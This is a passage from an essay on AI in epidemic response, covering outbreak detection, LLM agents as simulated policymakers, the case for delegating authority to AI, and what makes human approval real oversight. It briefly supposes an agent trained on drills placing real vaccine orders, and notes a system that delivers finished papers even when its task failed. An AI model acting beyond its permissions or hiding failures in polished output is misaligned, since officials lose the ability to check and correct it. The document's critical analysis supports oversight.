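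Koua credits this kind of intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. This is an official's own figure for a whole system that also includes mobile-phone alerts and weekly disease reports, so AI's share of the improvement is unclear. The value of those five days depends on how fast the disease spreads. If cases double every 20 days, as they did in West Africa in 2014, an outbreak is about 16% smaller when officials learn of it five days sooner. If cases double every five days, it is half the size. News scanning also can't replace laboratory tests of blood samples, and in Mongbwalu another ten days passed between the alert and the laboratory result.

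AI is also speeding up paperwork. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that an Ebola situation report now takes an hour instead of a day, though experts warn of opaque systems and unresolved risks. *La IA optimiza la respuesta contra el ébola en la RDC* (2026), from Euronews' Spanish edition, says WHO and the AI company Anthropic are using AI to speed up the response. The time saved is useful if staff spend some of it checking the draft. Richard Hatchett, who heads a global vaccine coalition, told Semafor in June that "we're kind of learning in real time".

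BEACON, a service that Boston University and the HealthMap project launched in April 2025, uses AI for more of the work. According to *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), BEACON's AI agents extract the facts from a news item, assess the source, judge how urgent the event is and draft a report. Human editors review and expand every draft before publishing it.

Other detection systems are still prototypes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reported in August that AI could help gather scattered outbreak information faster than people can. But its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) calls this work exploratory and says human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. Speed alone is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, because a fast model can still miss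 a cluster of deaths or report one that didn't happen.

The centre's researchers had been working on this since early 2024. In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), they had several language models extract data from WHO's outbreak bulletins and combined the answers. The Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, published in July 2026, says combining models makes the results more reliable. It also lists invented facts and slow knowledge updates among the technology's limits. Combining models also does little to correct errors they share.

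Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues searched news coverage for early signs of zoonotic outbreaks, which involve animal diseases that can also infect people. They ran Qwen 2.5, a fairly small language model, locally to sort more than 85,000 articles about 28 European countries. Official systems usually lag about two weeks behind the start of an animal outbreak, so there was plenty of room for earlier warning. But a system based on news coverage can only find outbreaks that someone has already noticed and written about.

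### Writing a better forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by a team at Google that writes scientific software. A person supplies the data, a description of the task and a score to improve. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it. A search procedure decides which version to work on next. Like Eva, it has to divide its effort between options that have done well and options it has barely tried.

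One test of the system was forecasting Covid hospital admissions in American states. It produced 14 models that scored better than the combined forecast of the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub. This is impressive because the combined forecast had usually been more accurate than any single team's.

However, the test was retrospective. The Hub's teams had to commit to their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, often using counts that hospitals later revised. Finding 14 winners among many candidates is also easier once the results are in. A fairer comparison would have the system submit forecasts every week alongside the human teams, with turning points scored separately.

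The method also needs many past outcomes to learn from. A government could have these for a disease that returns every winter, but in the first weeks of a new disease it would have almost none to calculate a score from. The system might then find whichever program best fits a few unreliable numbers.

### From a question to a finished paper

*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user types in a question and teams of AI agents search the literature, choose a model and its parameters, run the simulations, analyse the results and write a scientific paper. The user can let the system run alone or review each phase before the next one starts.

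EpidemIQs, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, completed a study in about 20 minutes at a cost of $1.57. Human experts gave its papers an average score of 8 out of 10. It also did better than a single agent with the same instructions and tools.

Every run of EpidemIQs produced a complete paper, but the average success rate on the tasks was only 79%, so roughly one time in five the user got a finished article that had failed at some part of its task. A human team that cannot solve a problem usually has nothing to hand in, which alerts others to the failure. EpidemIQs produces a paper even when it fails, so a reader has to check the work.

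The main test questions resembled advanced exam problems more than government requests. In one, a disease has an R₀ of 4 and people have three contacts on average. The system had to calculate what share of the population to vaccinate if people were chosen at random, and then if only people with exactly ten contacts were chosen.

To bring R down from 4 to 1, random vaccination has to cover 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the population. People with many contacts matter more because they are more likely to be infected and can infect more people. Someone with k contacts adds k(k − 1) to the potential for spread, which is 90 for a person with ten. The average over the whole population is 3 × 4 = 12, and it has to fall by 9, to 3. Vaccinating only people with ten contacts would therefore take 9/90, or 10%, of the population.

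This tests whether a system can do the mathematics, but not whether it can estimate R₀ or the pattern of contacts, which the question supplies. In March 2020, SPI-M-O's members could do the mathematics but had the wrong doubling time.

### An AI mayor in a simulated epidemic

The clearest test of an AI system as a policymaker is by Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*. They had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million people. Her instructions were to balance public health with the economy, and to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. From the sixth week of the epidemic, each week went as follows:

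1. The agent receives the latest case numbers, last week's level of restrictions and five memories of earlier weeks. Recent weeks are more likely to be among the five.
2. It forecasts the coming week's cases with the city fully open, then chooses a level of restrictions from 0% to 100%.
3. It forecasts cases at the level it has chosen and explains its decision in a sentence or two.
4. An SEIR model runs for seven days at that level, and the cycle starts again.

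Each simulation lasted a year. Transmission was 0.2 a day and people were infectious for ten days, so R₀ was 2. A full shutdown cut transmission by 80%, which lowered R to 0.4. In the early months, when nearly everyone was susceptible, restrictions at 62.5% of a full shutdown were enough to hold R at 1.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran this in two versions of the city. In the first, people change their behaviour only when the mayor orders them to. In the second, they also become more careful as cases rise, which the model represents by dividing transmission by 1 + C/2,000, where C is the number of daily cases. At 2,000 cases a day, this halves transmission, so R falls to 1 without any restrictions.

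They also varied the agent. Some agents received a paragraph explaining how epidemics grow and how restrictions and public caution affect them. In other runs, ten copies of the agent answered independently each week and the program averaged their decisions. The researchers ran each combination ten times and compared total cases over the year with those under the basic agent:

| Agent | People react only to orders | People also become cautious |
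|---|---|---|
| One agent with the explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten agents averaged, no explanation | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Ten agents averaged, with the explanation | About half as many | About a third fewer |

The basic agent mostly tightened restrictions after cases had risen and relaxed them after they had fallen. With the one-paragraph explanation, it acted earlier. The explanation made a large difference, which is encouraging, but whoever writes it therefore has a lot of influence over the policy.

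Averaging ten agents' decisions made things worse, which is more surprising. Inertia, which Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan mention, seems a better explanation than their suggestion that one bad decision, such as lifting all restrictions, can spoil the average. In their statistical analysis, the strongest predictor of an agent's decision was the previous week's restriction level. If ten cautious agents average out at a weak restriction, all ten see that level the next week and tend to stay close to it. One bad decision can't be the whole reason, because a single agent can also lift all restrictions, with no others to offset it.

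The same analysis found that agents with memories of higher case numbers chose weaker restrictions. They seem to have got used to a severe epidemic, as people do. An agency might not expect this of software, so it is worth testing for.

The study measured cases, forecasting errors and transmission, but not economic harm. An agent that closed the whole city in week six and never reopened it would have had almost no cases and the best result in the study. The explained agents controlled the epidemic better, but the results don't show whether they balanced health and the economy better, as they had been instructed to do. In the city with cautious residents, the researchers thought the explained agent did well by responding faster, not necessarily by imposing more restrictions. That would be an improvement however much weight one reasonably gives to lost business.

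The simulated epidemic was also much easier to manage than the real one. With these parameters, infections double about every 11 days, so they grow by about half between weekly decisions. At the 3-day doubling time of March 2020, they would grow fivefold. The agent also received complete case counts with no delay, and the explanatory paragraph it received was always correct. In the first city, the agent learned from it that people ignored the disease unless the government acted. In 2020, neither the Treasury nor SPI-M-O could say how people would behave.

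A number can easily be mislabelled on its way to an AI system. The prompt gives a daily average for the epidemic's latest week but labels it as the number of cases in that week. It also includes the weekly number of flu cases in flu season, 700, to give the agent a sense of scale. An agent that took the epidemic figure for a weekly total would have thought the epidemic was a seventh of its true size.

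When ten agents voted, the program saved only one agent's written explanation. Anyone who later wanted to know why the city had restrictions of, say, 34% would read the reasons of an agent that might have voted for 10% or 60%.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan also acknowledge leaving out other factors, including hospital capacity, age, legal limits, public backlash and elections. They tested only one model in full, after finding that the older GPT-4 gave inconsistent responses. Much stronger models are now available and might well act earlier without the explanation. But a test of a stronger model in the same setup would still lack an economic score and use unusually convenient data.

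### Agents that coordinate travel

A government's response to an outbreak also affects its neighbours. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned an AI agent to each of several US states and had the agents negotiate over travel. The study used real data on infections and travel from April to December 2020.

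In the main experiment, the agents could change when travellers arrived but not the total number. If 80,000 people would travel from one state to another over eight weeks, an agent might allow 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, instead of 10,000 every week. The agents exchanged information about their epidemics, agreed on a schedule, and received the simulated results before planning the next period.

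In a test with five states, this led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34% fewer deaths than under the real policies. The gains were largest in states with looser rules, such as Mississippi and Texas. A random schedule did worse than the real policies. Simple travel rules based on changes in the epidemic did better, though not as well as the agents. The agents' lead over those rules is the better measure of what language models add, since a government could adopt the rules without AI.

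Some of the reduction may only be delay, because R stayed above 1 under the agents' plan and the epidemic kept growing. For example, if infections in a state double every 30 days and the new schedule sets the epidemic back by three weeks, the state will have had about 38% fewer infections when the simulation stops on 31 December, simply because it is three weeks behind. In Arizona and Virginia, infections fell by only about 10%, while deaths fell by 29% and 41%. Rescheduling a journey doesn't make an infection less deadly, so perhaps many of those deaths would have come in January. A delay would still have been useful in December 2020, because vaccination was just beginning.

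The plan would also be very hard to carry out, and no state has tried it. American states don't have border posts to enforce a weekly quota, and a person travelling to a funeral can't wait until week four. The simulation changes the travel figures directly, so it leaves out refusals, lawsuits and drivers who take another road. Shi and colleagues call their agents assistants, which would put them at the "recommend" level.

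### EpiWorld and learned simulators

One weakness of the earlier studies is that somebody has to write the simulator's equations. The system in *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a simulator, called a world model, from past data on how infections, hospital admissions and deaths in connected regions change after different measures. A language model proposes a policy, the world model predicts its effects, and the language model revises its proposal.

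EpiWorld also limits what the language model may propose. Fixed rules based on public health protocols exclude some actions, such as breaking the agreed order of priority for vaccines or imposing disproportionate restrictions. The language model can then use standard tools, such as those for estimating R, and draw on a library of lessons from earlier simulations. These lessons can adjust the tools' settings but cannot change the rules. Memon and colleagues intend the system to make recommendations for experts to approve.

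On past data for Covid and influenza, the system reduced cumulative hospital admissions by about 16% on average across six language models, and by up to 59% in the best case. The average is the more useful figure because a government cannot count on getting the best case. The system also did better than older methods for optimising policy. When tested on conditions unlike its training data, the world model had the lowest error at epidemic peaks of all the forecasting methods compared. This is promising because human forecasters did worst at turning points.

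But the fall in admissions is a calculation, because nobody carried out the policies. Governments usually tighten restrictions when hospitals are filling up, so strict measures and high admissions go together in the historical data. A simulator that learns from these data has to separate the effect of the measures from the reason for them, and it has no examples of measures that nobody tried.

An optimiser also tends to favour policies that its simulator overrates by mistake. Suppose that ten policies have exactly the same effect, but the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. On average, the policy that looks best will appear about 15% better than it is. Some of a chosen policy's apparent gain may still be real, and testing the policy in a second simulator that the system did not use to choose it would help separate the real gain from the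 error. The library of lessons needs the same check, because a lesson learned from a simulator's mistake will affect later advice.

Testing language models on past outbreaks raises another difficulty. The training data for a model trained after 2020 probably includes a great deal about how Covid spread in the United States and which policies people later regretted. The model may do well partly because that data contains the outcome, which would not be true of a new outbreak. Tests should therefore include invented diseases or recent outbreaks missing from the training data.

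### How reliable the systems are

The policy studies mostly report averages over many runs, but officials would depend on what a system does on a particular day. Even a low error rate can add up to many mistakes. If a system reads 200 outbreak reports a day and gets 97% of them right, it still makes six mistakes a day. People can catch some of these by running the system twice and checking the reports where the two results differ, but they will not catch a mistake that the system makes both times.

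Failures are harder to spot in a finished report. A modeller might notice errors in a paper from a system like EpidemIQs, but a minister's office that receives only a well-written summary has little chance of spotting them. Somebody needs to check the numbers and the code, as Eglen did with CovidSim, and to do so before the decision is made.

A system might also misjudge whether a situation is real. Systems for crisis response will have to train mostly on exercises, because real pandemics are rare. An agent that has closed many simulated cities without consequences may act too freely in a real one, or order real vaccines during a drill. The simulator studies cannot show how likely these mistakes are, because their agents' decisions affected only simulated epidemics. Cutting the agent off from real ordering systems during a drill would be safer than relying on it to recognise the drill.

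### Public health staff are already using AI

Many epidemiologists have started using ChatGPT while researchers test these elaborate systems. A team led by the Public Health Agency of Canada surveyed people in Canadian, European and US field epidemiology programmes, which train staff to investigate outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports that 66% of the 105 respondents used AI at work, but only one in five had received any training in it. Fewer than half said their institution had guidelines.

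The survey dates from late 2024, so use has probably grown since. About half of those invited took part, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Use was highest in the European programme, at 89%, compared with 54% in each of the other two.

Of the users, 91% had AI help them find errors in their code, and 75% had it write code. An outbreak analysis may depend on that code. For example, a trainee who asks a chatbot to fix a program that counts cases by date could get one that runs without error messages but drops every case with a missing date. The agency's managers may not have decided to use AI in the analysis, or even know that anyone did.

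Epidemiologists' training is starting to catch up with AI. In August 2026, CDC offered field epidemiology training programmes a resource on bringing AI into their work, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)*. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control expects its own trainees to evaluate critically whether to use generative AI, as set out in *Annex 17. Do's and Don'ts*.

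The European centre is also preparing Epi+, a multilingual platform for detecting health threats, for use in nine pilot countries in 2027. According to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026), 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts attended training in Rome in November 2026. However much Epi+ relies on AI, its users, unlike most of the people in the survey, will have had some training before they need it in an outbreak.

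## Does the need for speed justify delegation?

AI systems have so far set epidemic policy only in simulations. There is still a serious argument for letting one act in a real epidemic, which is that people take too long. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. While infections are doubling every few days, each day of delay costs lives and makes harsher restrictions necessary later.
2. Governments have delayed for weeks, even with good scientists and plenty of warning.
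3. An AI system with the power to act would have acted sooner, and its decisions would have been at least as good.
4. Acting too fast is a cheaper mistake than acting too slowly, because a government can lift a restriction but cannot undo an infection.
5. Governments should therefore give AI systems some authority to act.

The conclusion is only that AI systems should have some authority. That could include the power to ban livestock movements but not the power to impose a national lockdown.

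### The cost of a week

In June 2020 Ferguson told MPs that acting a week earlier might have halved deaths up to that point. He later called this figure deliberately conservative. His team's best estimate of the doubling time in mid-March was about four days, and at that rate infections grow 3.4-fold in a week.

Ferguson also points out that a government that acts earlier can use milder measures without more people dying. A rough calculation shows how much milder. If R stays constant and below 1, each current infection leads to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, counting itself. The first lockdown brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.7, and at 0.6 each infection leads to 2.5. A week earlier there were 3.4 times fewer infections, so each could have led to about 8.4 without raising the total, which would happen at an R of 0.88. From a starting R of 2.8, the government would have had to prevent 69%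 of transmission instead of 79%. The milder measures would have had to last longer, because infections fall slowly when R is just below 1.

### The Inquiry's verdict

In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". She called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that none of the four had planned how to impose or lift a mandatory lockdown. Many of the same failings recurred in the autumn, which she called "inexcusable" because scientists had long predicted a second wave and the governments by then had far better data and more tests.

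Welsh ministers received clear advice on 5 October 2020 that Wales needed further restrictions. They did not ask for modelling of a short lockdown until 11 October, and the lockdown began on 23 October, according to the Inquiry's summary. Northern Ireland's ministers were divided along party lines. Their advisers wanted six weeks of restrictions, but the ministers chose four, extended them by a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two. Cases rose by 25% in the week without restrictions.

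But elected governments weren't always slow. Scotland's quick local restrictions kept cases lower that autumn and avoided a national lockdown until the Alpha variant spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* notes that when the Delta variant appeared in 2021, all four governments postponed reopening to vaccinate more people first. The Inquiry's finding of delay is convincing even if one doubts its figure of 23,000 deaths. Whether an AI system would have done better depends on what caused the delay.

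### March 2020: missing data

On 16 March 2020, the day SAGE advised stronger measures, its members thought UK cases might be doubling every 5 to 6 days, according to *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020). Two days later, they still considered 5 to 7 days reasonable, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, attended that second meeting, so SAGE did not lack analytical talent. SAGE did not adopt a figure of 3 to 4 days, for intensive-care patients, until 23 March. Ferguson's calculations from hospital data give 3.7 to 4.2 days.

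Some scientists had better figures earlier. On 28 January Ferguson told another advisory committee that cases in China seemed to be doubling every three to four days. *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020) reports that on 17 March he gave an ITV journalist a new baseline of 4.3 days. SAGE met the next day, but Ferguson was ill with Covid and had to dial in over a connection he called "fairly awful". An AI system that read every group's latest results could have pointed out the discrepancy, which might have saved up to five days.

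A faster calculation would not have settled the true doubling time. Between 9 and 16 March, the UK's total of confirmed cases rose from 319 to 1,543, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days. But laboratories also tested about 5,300 people a day in the week to 15 March, up from about 2,000 a day the week before. If confirmed cases rise in proportion to tests, the real growth was only about 1.8-fold and the doubling time was about eight days. This correction is too crude to rely on, but it shows how little anyone could learn from case counts alone.

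The scientists made a larger error about how far the epidemic had progressed. The detailed case list of 11 March included only 16 hospital patients whose infections had no link to travel. By 21 March hospitals were reporting 2,156 Covid patients. Even if infections had been doubling every three days, 16 patients would have become only about 160 by then. Ferguson concluded that the earlier data had missed more than 90% of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further on than the scientists had thought.

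A handful of people at Public Health England were working 18-hour days to organise the case data. In the list of 13 March, 521 of the 745 cases had no travel history recorded, so modellers could not tell who had caught the virus in Britain. The NHS had begun counting Covid patients in its hospitals that week, but Ferguson only learned of this on 16 March. An AI system could have helped to link these records and chase hospitals for missing entries, but it could not have counted patients whom nobody had tested.

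People disagree about how much the doubling time mattered. Vallance has said that SAGE changed its advice in mid-March because it realised that poor, delayed data had led it to underestimate how fast the virus was spreading. In a letter to the Inquiry, the bloggers julesandjames (2023) argue that this conflicts with the minutes. They seem to be right, because SAGE was still using the longer doubling time on 18 March. A better estimate would have strengthened the case for lockdown, but SAGE abandoned its earlier approach for other reasons.

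Even with perfect records and instant analysis, SAGE could not have known immediately whether the measures of 16 March were working, because infected people take time to fall ill. It expected to wait two to three weeks for reliable data. If the measures had failed and infections had kept doubling every four days, infections would have grown 11-fold in two weeks. Anyone deciding on a lockdown before the data arrived, human or AI, had to do so without knowing whether it was necessary. The best available substitute was data on people's movements. *SAGE 18 minutes* reports that by 23 March, footfall at London's transport hubs had fallen by 80% to 90% over the weekend, but had fallen less in shops and trebled in parks.

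### September 2020: a political choice

By September, random swab surveys were tracking infections across the population, and SAGE's advice was early and fairly consistent. On 10 September its members noted that European countries that had responded earlier and more comprehensively might need restrictions for less time (*SAGE 56 minutes*, 2020). A week later they discussed a circuit breaker. *Fifty seventh SAGE meeting on Covid 19* estimates that two weeks of restrictions like those of late May could delay the epidemic by about four weeks if infections had been growing by 4% a day. The delay comes to four weeks if infections then fall by 4% a day during the restrictions, because that avoids two weeks of growth and reverses another two.

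On 21 September SAGE put a circuit breaker on its shortlist of measures to consider introducing immediately, and warned that infections might be doubling every seven days. Three days later, *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020) repeated that further measures would be more effective the earlier they began. The BBC reported that the government instead made pubs and restaurants close at 10 p.m. In October the government introduced local tiers of restrictions. The national lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice. Infections growing by 4% a day would increase about sixfold in that time.

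Johnson therefore had the analysis he needed to see the danger, but he repeatedly changed his mind about acting on it. Robert Jenrick, a cabinet minister, defended the government's "robust action", which he said had balanced the effects on the economy. Johnson had some grounds for caution. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) describes the evidence on the benefits and harms of individual measures as generally weak and leaves the economic effects for policymakers to consider. According to the Inquiry's summary, ministers may reject scientific advice, but they must clearly understand their reasons and the consequences. SAGE's minutes record that an analysis of the economic effects was under way, but a month later Johnson was still asking for one.

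An AI system could have helped by speeding up that analysis, but faster epidemiology would have made little difference. A system with the power to order a circuit breaker might have acted in September, but only because it would have taken the choice away from the prime minister.

Supporters of delegation can reply that politicians' reluctance is the problem. Restrictions hurt voters immediately, while the deaths they prevent would come later, and nobody can identify the people saved. Many governments let central banks set interest rates for a similar reason. But central banks usually work towards a target set by law or the government, and their officials have to explain their decisions in public. No government has agreed on a comparable target for weighing deaths against lost schooling and work.

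There is also no good evidence that an AI system would have decided at least as well. The AI mayor in the simulated city mostly acted late, as Johnson did, unless its instructions explained how epidemics grow. It also had complete, up-to-date case counts, which nobody had in March 2020.

### What a review is worth

One way to act faster is to skip the review of a proposed measure. Whether this is wise depends on how likely the review is to prevent a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, and how much harm the epidemic would do during the review.

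Suppose a review lowers the chance of taking a wrong action by p, and a wrong action costs C. Let H be the harm that the epidemic will still cause if the measure starts today. If infections double every T days, a delay of d days raises that harm to H × 2^(d/T). The review is worth its delay when

p × C > H × (2^(d/T) − 1).

In an invented example with all harms measured in the same units, H is 1,000 and the review cuts the chance of a mistake from 15% to 5%, so p is 0.1. Wrongly closing restaurants for two weeks does 1,000 units of harm, while wrongly taking an irreversible measure, such as killing healthy herds, does 4,000. The review therefore prevents an expected 100 units of harm for the closure and 400 for the irreversible measure.

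| Doubling time | Cost of a two-day review | Longest review worth having for the closure | Longest review worth having for the irreversible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 587 | 10 hours | 35 hours |
| 7 days | 219 | 23 hours | 3.4 days |
| 20 days | 72 | 2.8 days | 9.7 days |

A two-day review of the closure is worthwhile only in the slowest epidemic. A two-day review of the irreversible measure is also worthwhile when infections double every seven days. The longest worthwhile review is proportional to the doubling time, so officials who misjudge the doubling time will also misjudge how long they can usefully deliberate.

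The calculation slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because waiting does harm only if the measure was needed. Correcting for this would not change which two-day reviews are worthwhile. The size of the epidemic matters more. If H were 10,000 and infections were doubling every three days, the longest worthwhile review of the same closure would be about an hour. A review that only adds a signature does not lower the chance of a mistake, so it isn't worth any delay.

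SPI-M-O's review took about a day and a half. If infections double every four days, they grow by 30% in that time. That growth matters, but the delays that Hallett criticised lasted for weeks, and ministers were not checking anything for most of that time. Removing such a review would have saved one or two of the 45 days in the autumn.

### The cost of false alarms

The claim that fast mistakes are cheaper also leaves out false alarms. In 1976, for example, the United States began vaccinating its whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The Inquiry examined a threat that turned out to be real, but a system permitted to act early would also respond to many that did not. Suppose it closes restaurants in response to ten alarms, only one of which is a real epidemic. With the numbers above, the nine mistaken closures cost 9,000, while acting a week earlier in the real epidemic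 saves about 4,000 if infections double every three days. The system would do more harm than good unless it could identify real threats more reliably, use a cheaper measure or act at a point when acting early would save more.

Some restrictions are also only partly reversible. A minister can end a lockdown in a day, but that doesn't restore the months of school that children missed. Hallett found that the lockdowns had brought ordinary childhood to a halt and delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses. By contrast, if an AI system sends extra tests to the wrong city for a day, officials can redirect the next day's supply.

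### Authorising measures in advance

A government can make the difficult decision before the emergency, which lets it act faster without giving an AI system any new discretion. Parliament could approve a measure, its trigger and its end date. Once the trigger was reached, the measure would start unless a minister cancelled it. In September 2020, SAGE's members thought that planning a circuit breaker ahead might reduce the harm it did and make the government less likely to need similar restrictions at short notice. The Welsh and Northern Irish circuit breakers coincided with the half-term school holiday, but England's second lockdown did not.

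Announcing a measure in advance can also backfire. SAGE worried that people might hold a "pre-circuit-breaker party". And a threshold chosen months earlier may no longer indicate the same danger, as happened in Germany once many people were vaccinated.

An automatic trigger also depends on the same data that human decision-makers use. The highest trigger that Ferguson's team tested in Report 9 was 400 intensive-care admissions in a week, and Britain had passed it by 22 March, the day before lockdown. Starting a lockdown at that threshold might therefore have gained very little time. If admissions were doubling every four days, they would have reached 100 in a week about eight days earlier, around 14 March. But modellers first received data from the national system for reporting intensive-care cases on 16 March. An automatic rule could still have brought the lockdown forward by about a week,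 provided somebody had chosen the lower threshold beforehand and the early hospital returns were complete enough.

For a new disease, officials may not know enough to choose a good threshold. They can still prepare legal orders, public messages and support for people who can't work, so that ministers can act as soon as they decide to. Hallett thought the four governments should have had plans from the start for imposing restrictions and lifting them.

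### Why elected authority matters

Ferguson believes that scientists who advise governments should not use that position to campaign for particular policies. One of his reasons is that they have no more democratic right to determine policy than any other citizen. The same is true of an AI system and the company that built it. An order to stay at home takes away most people's freedom of movement, and people have more reason to accept it if they can vote out whoever gave it.

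Legitimacy has practical effects too. SAGE advised on 18 March 2020 that the measures already announced should have a significant effect, provided enough people complied. People may be less willing to obey an order when no politician will take responsibility for it. But ministers can lose public trust in other ways. Hallett found that reports of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers had undermined confidence in their governments.

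A supporter of delegation could reply that parliaments already grant powers to unelected officials, and that a minister can answer for an AI system just as for a civil servant. Elected government also did not prevent the chaos in Northern Ireland. Hallett describes preserving life as a government's "overarching duty", so ministers cannot excuse a deadly delay by pointing out that they were elected.

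These are good reasons to let a system carry out measures that Parliament has approved, but weaker reasons to let it decide which freedoms to restrict, because then nobody with a mandate would have made the central choice. In 2020 the UK government relied on public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law for emergencies. Hallett found that this enabled rapid action but reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. The Inquiry recommended safeguards such as time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use. These would be even more important if software could issue new restrictions in minutes.

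### What the argument supports

Much of the delay in March 2020 came from missing data, and an AI system does not need power over the public to reduce that delay. Officials could let a system link hospital and laboratory records, request missing data and warn ministers when the modellers' estimates disagree, without approving each step.

There is also a case for letting a system start some measures by itself, if Parliament has approved them in advance and a false alarm would do little harm. It might ban livestock movements after the first confirmed case of foot-and-mouth, or move testing supplies to a town where infections are rising. The need for speed does not justify letting a system order a national lockdown. Even if infections double every three days, they grow by only about 1% in an hour, so there is time to consult the prime minister.

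A deadline would be a better remedy than delegation for the hesitation of autumn 2020. When a system's estimates cross an agreed threshold, the prime minister could have 24 hours to accept the recommended measure or publish reasons for refusing it. At the seven-day doubling time that SAGE thought possible in September, infections would grow by about 10% in those 24 hours.

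## When human approval is real oversight

A prime minister who has 24 hours to accept or refuse a recommendation could spend them questioning advisers. The same prime minister could also sign after five minutes because the system was right last time, and the official record might look identical. Approval only works as oversight if the person had a real chance of noticing a mistake and preventing it. That depends on six conditions, and officials can check all of them before a crisis:

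| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Divide the hours available by the number of approvals, and compare the result with how long a proper check takes in an exercise |
| Understanding | Ask the person what the output assumes and what would make it wrong |
| Another source | Name some evidence that does not come through the system |
| Authority to refuse | Look for past refusals, and for what happened to the people who refused |
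| A workable alternative | Ask what staff would do in the next hour if the answer were no |
| Responsibility | Name in advance the person who will have to explain the decision |

One missing condition can make the others useless. An official who has to approve 200 delivery orders in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, regardless of training or seniority.

### Ministers and the models

The Covid Inquiry obtained the diary Patrick Vallance kept during the pandemic. On 4 May 2020, after a meeting about schools, he wrote that models would not provide the answer and that Boris Johnson was "clearly bamboozled". In another entry he wrote that watching the prime minister "get his head round stats" was awful, and that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand.

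A minister who hears only that a measure "halves the risk" of dying can't tell whether it would prevent ten deaths or 100,000 in a population of ten million. If it cuts each person's risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the relative reduction is 50%, but the absolute reduction is only 1 in 10,000, which means 1,000 deaths prevented.

Vallance wrote the diary to unwind at the end of long days and did not mean to publish it, so it records his frustration as well as Johnson's difficulties. He told the Inquiry that Johnson had given up science at 15 and that advisers often had to repeat their explanations. He also recalled a call with scientific advisers from other countries, who laughed when one of them mentioned a leader's trouble with exponential curves, because all their leaders had the same problem. A government should therefore design oversight that does not depend on having an unusually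 numerate leader.

A leader who misreads a number can still be a useful check if an adviser understands it. In August 2020, Johnson took a published fatality rate of 0.04 to mean 0.04%, according to messages that *The Daily Telegraph* published in 2023. The figure was a proportion and meant 4%. He had raised it with his advisers, and they corrected him.

Ministers need to know what a model's results would mean in practice, even if they can't follow its equations. Neil Ferguson was testing this understanding when he asked Downing Street's representatives whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

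The number of questions ministers ask also shows little about whether their approval is real oversight, because they can ask a great many and still learn very little. The most useful question of March 2020 was probably the one Ferguson asked the NHS, whether it could cope under any mitigation scenario, because the answer could change the plan and came from outside the models. Matt Hancock suspected that people without symptoms were spreading the virus and had the authority to act, but he had no other source of evidence.

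Ministers had only days to decide in March 2020, but that autumn they had more than six weeks between SAGE's advice on a circuit breaker and the second lockdown. Johnson refused the circuit breaker, so he was not simply approving whatever the scientists recommended. But a politician can refuse advice with as little scrutiny as he might approve it, and Johnson refused this advice without a proper economic analysis.

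Ministers were better placed to refuse in December 2021, when they kept to Plan B despite the Omicron scenarios. The booster campaign was a workable alternative, and outside analysts had published a more optimistic view. In March 2020, by contrast, anyone who doubted the plan to flatten the wave had no prepared lockdown plan to propose instead. The mild outcome of the Omicron wave doesn't prove that ministers reasoned well, since nobody could be sure when they decided how severe Omicron would be in Britain.

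Responsibility was also unclear, because ministers said they were following the science. The Inquiry did not question Johnson in public until December 2023, more than three and a half years after the first lockdown. The prospect of being questioned years later probably does little to make anyone read a chart more carefully.

Hospital staff sometimes had even less chance to check a system's output. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by Europe's science academies, describes how hospitals adopted AI tools to detect Covid in chest scans. British health workers reported that their workload had forced them to set aside their doubts about the technology. Staff shortages also brought in less experienced clinicians, who are more likely to accept an AI system's suggestions. Later reviews found a high risk of bias in the vast majority of these tools.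 Some developers had taken their positive cases from one setting and their negative cases from another. A program could therefore have learned to recognise the setting instead of the disease, and a doctor looking at one scan could not have detected this.

### Experiments on people who supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having students monitor instruments in a simulated aircraft. The instruments were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, users followed it about 65% of the time.

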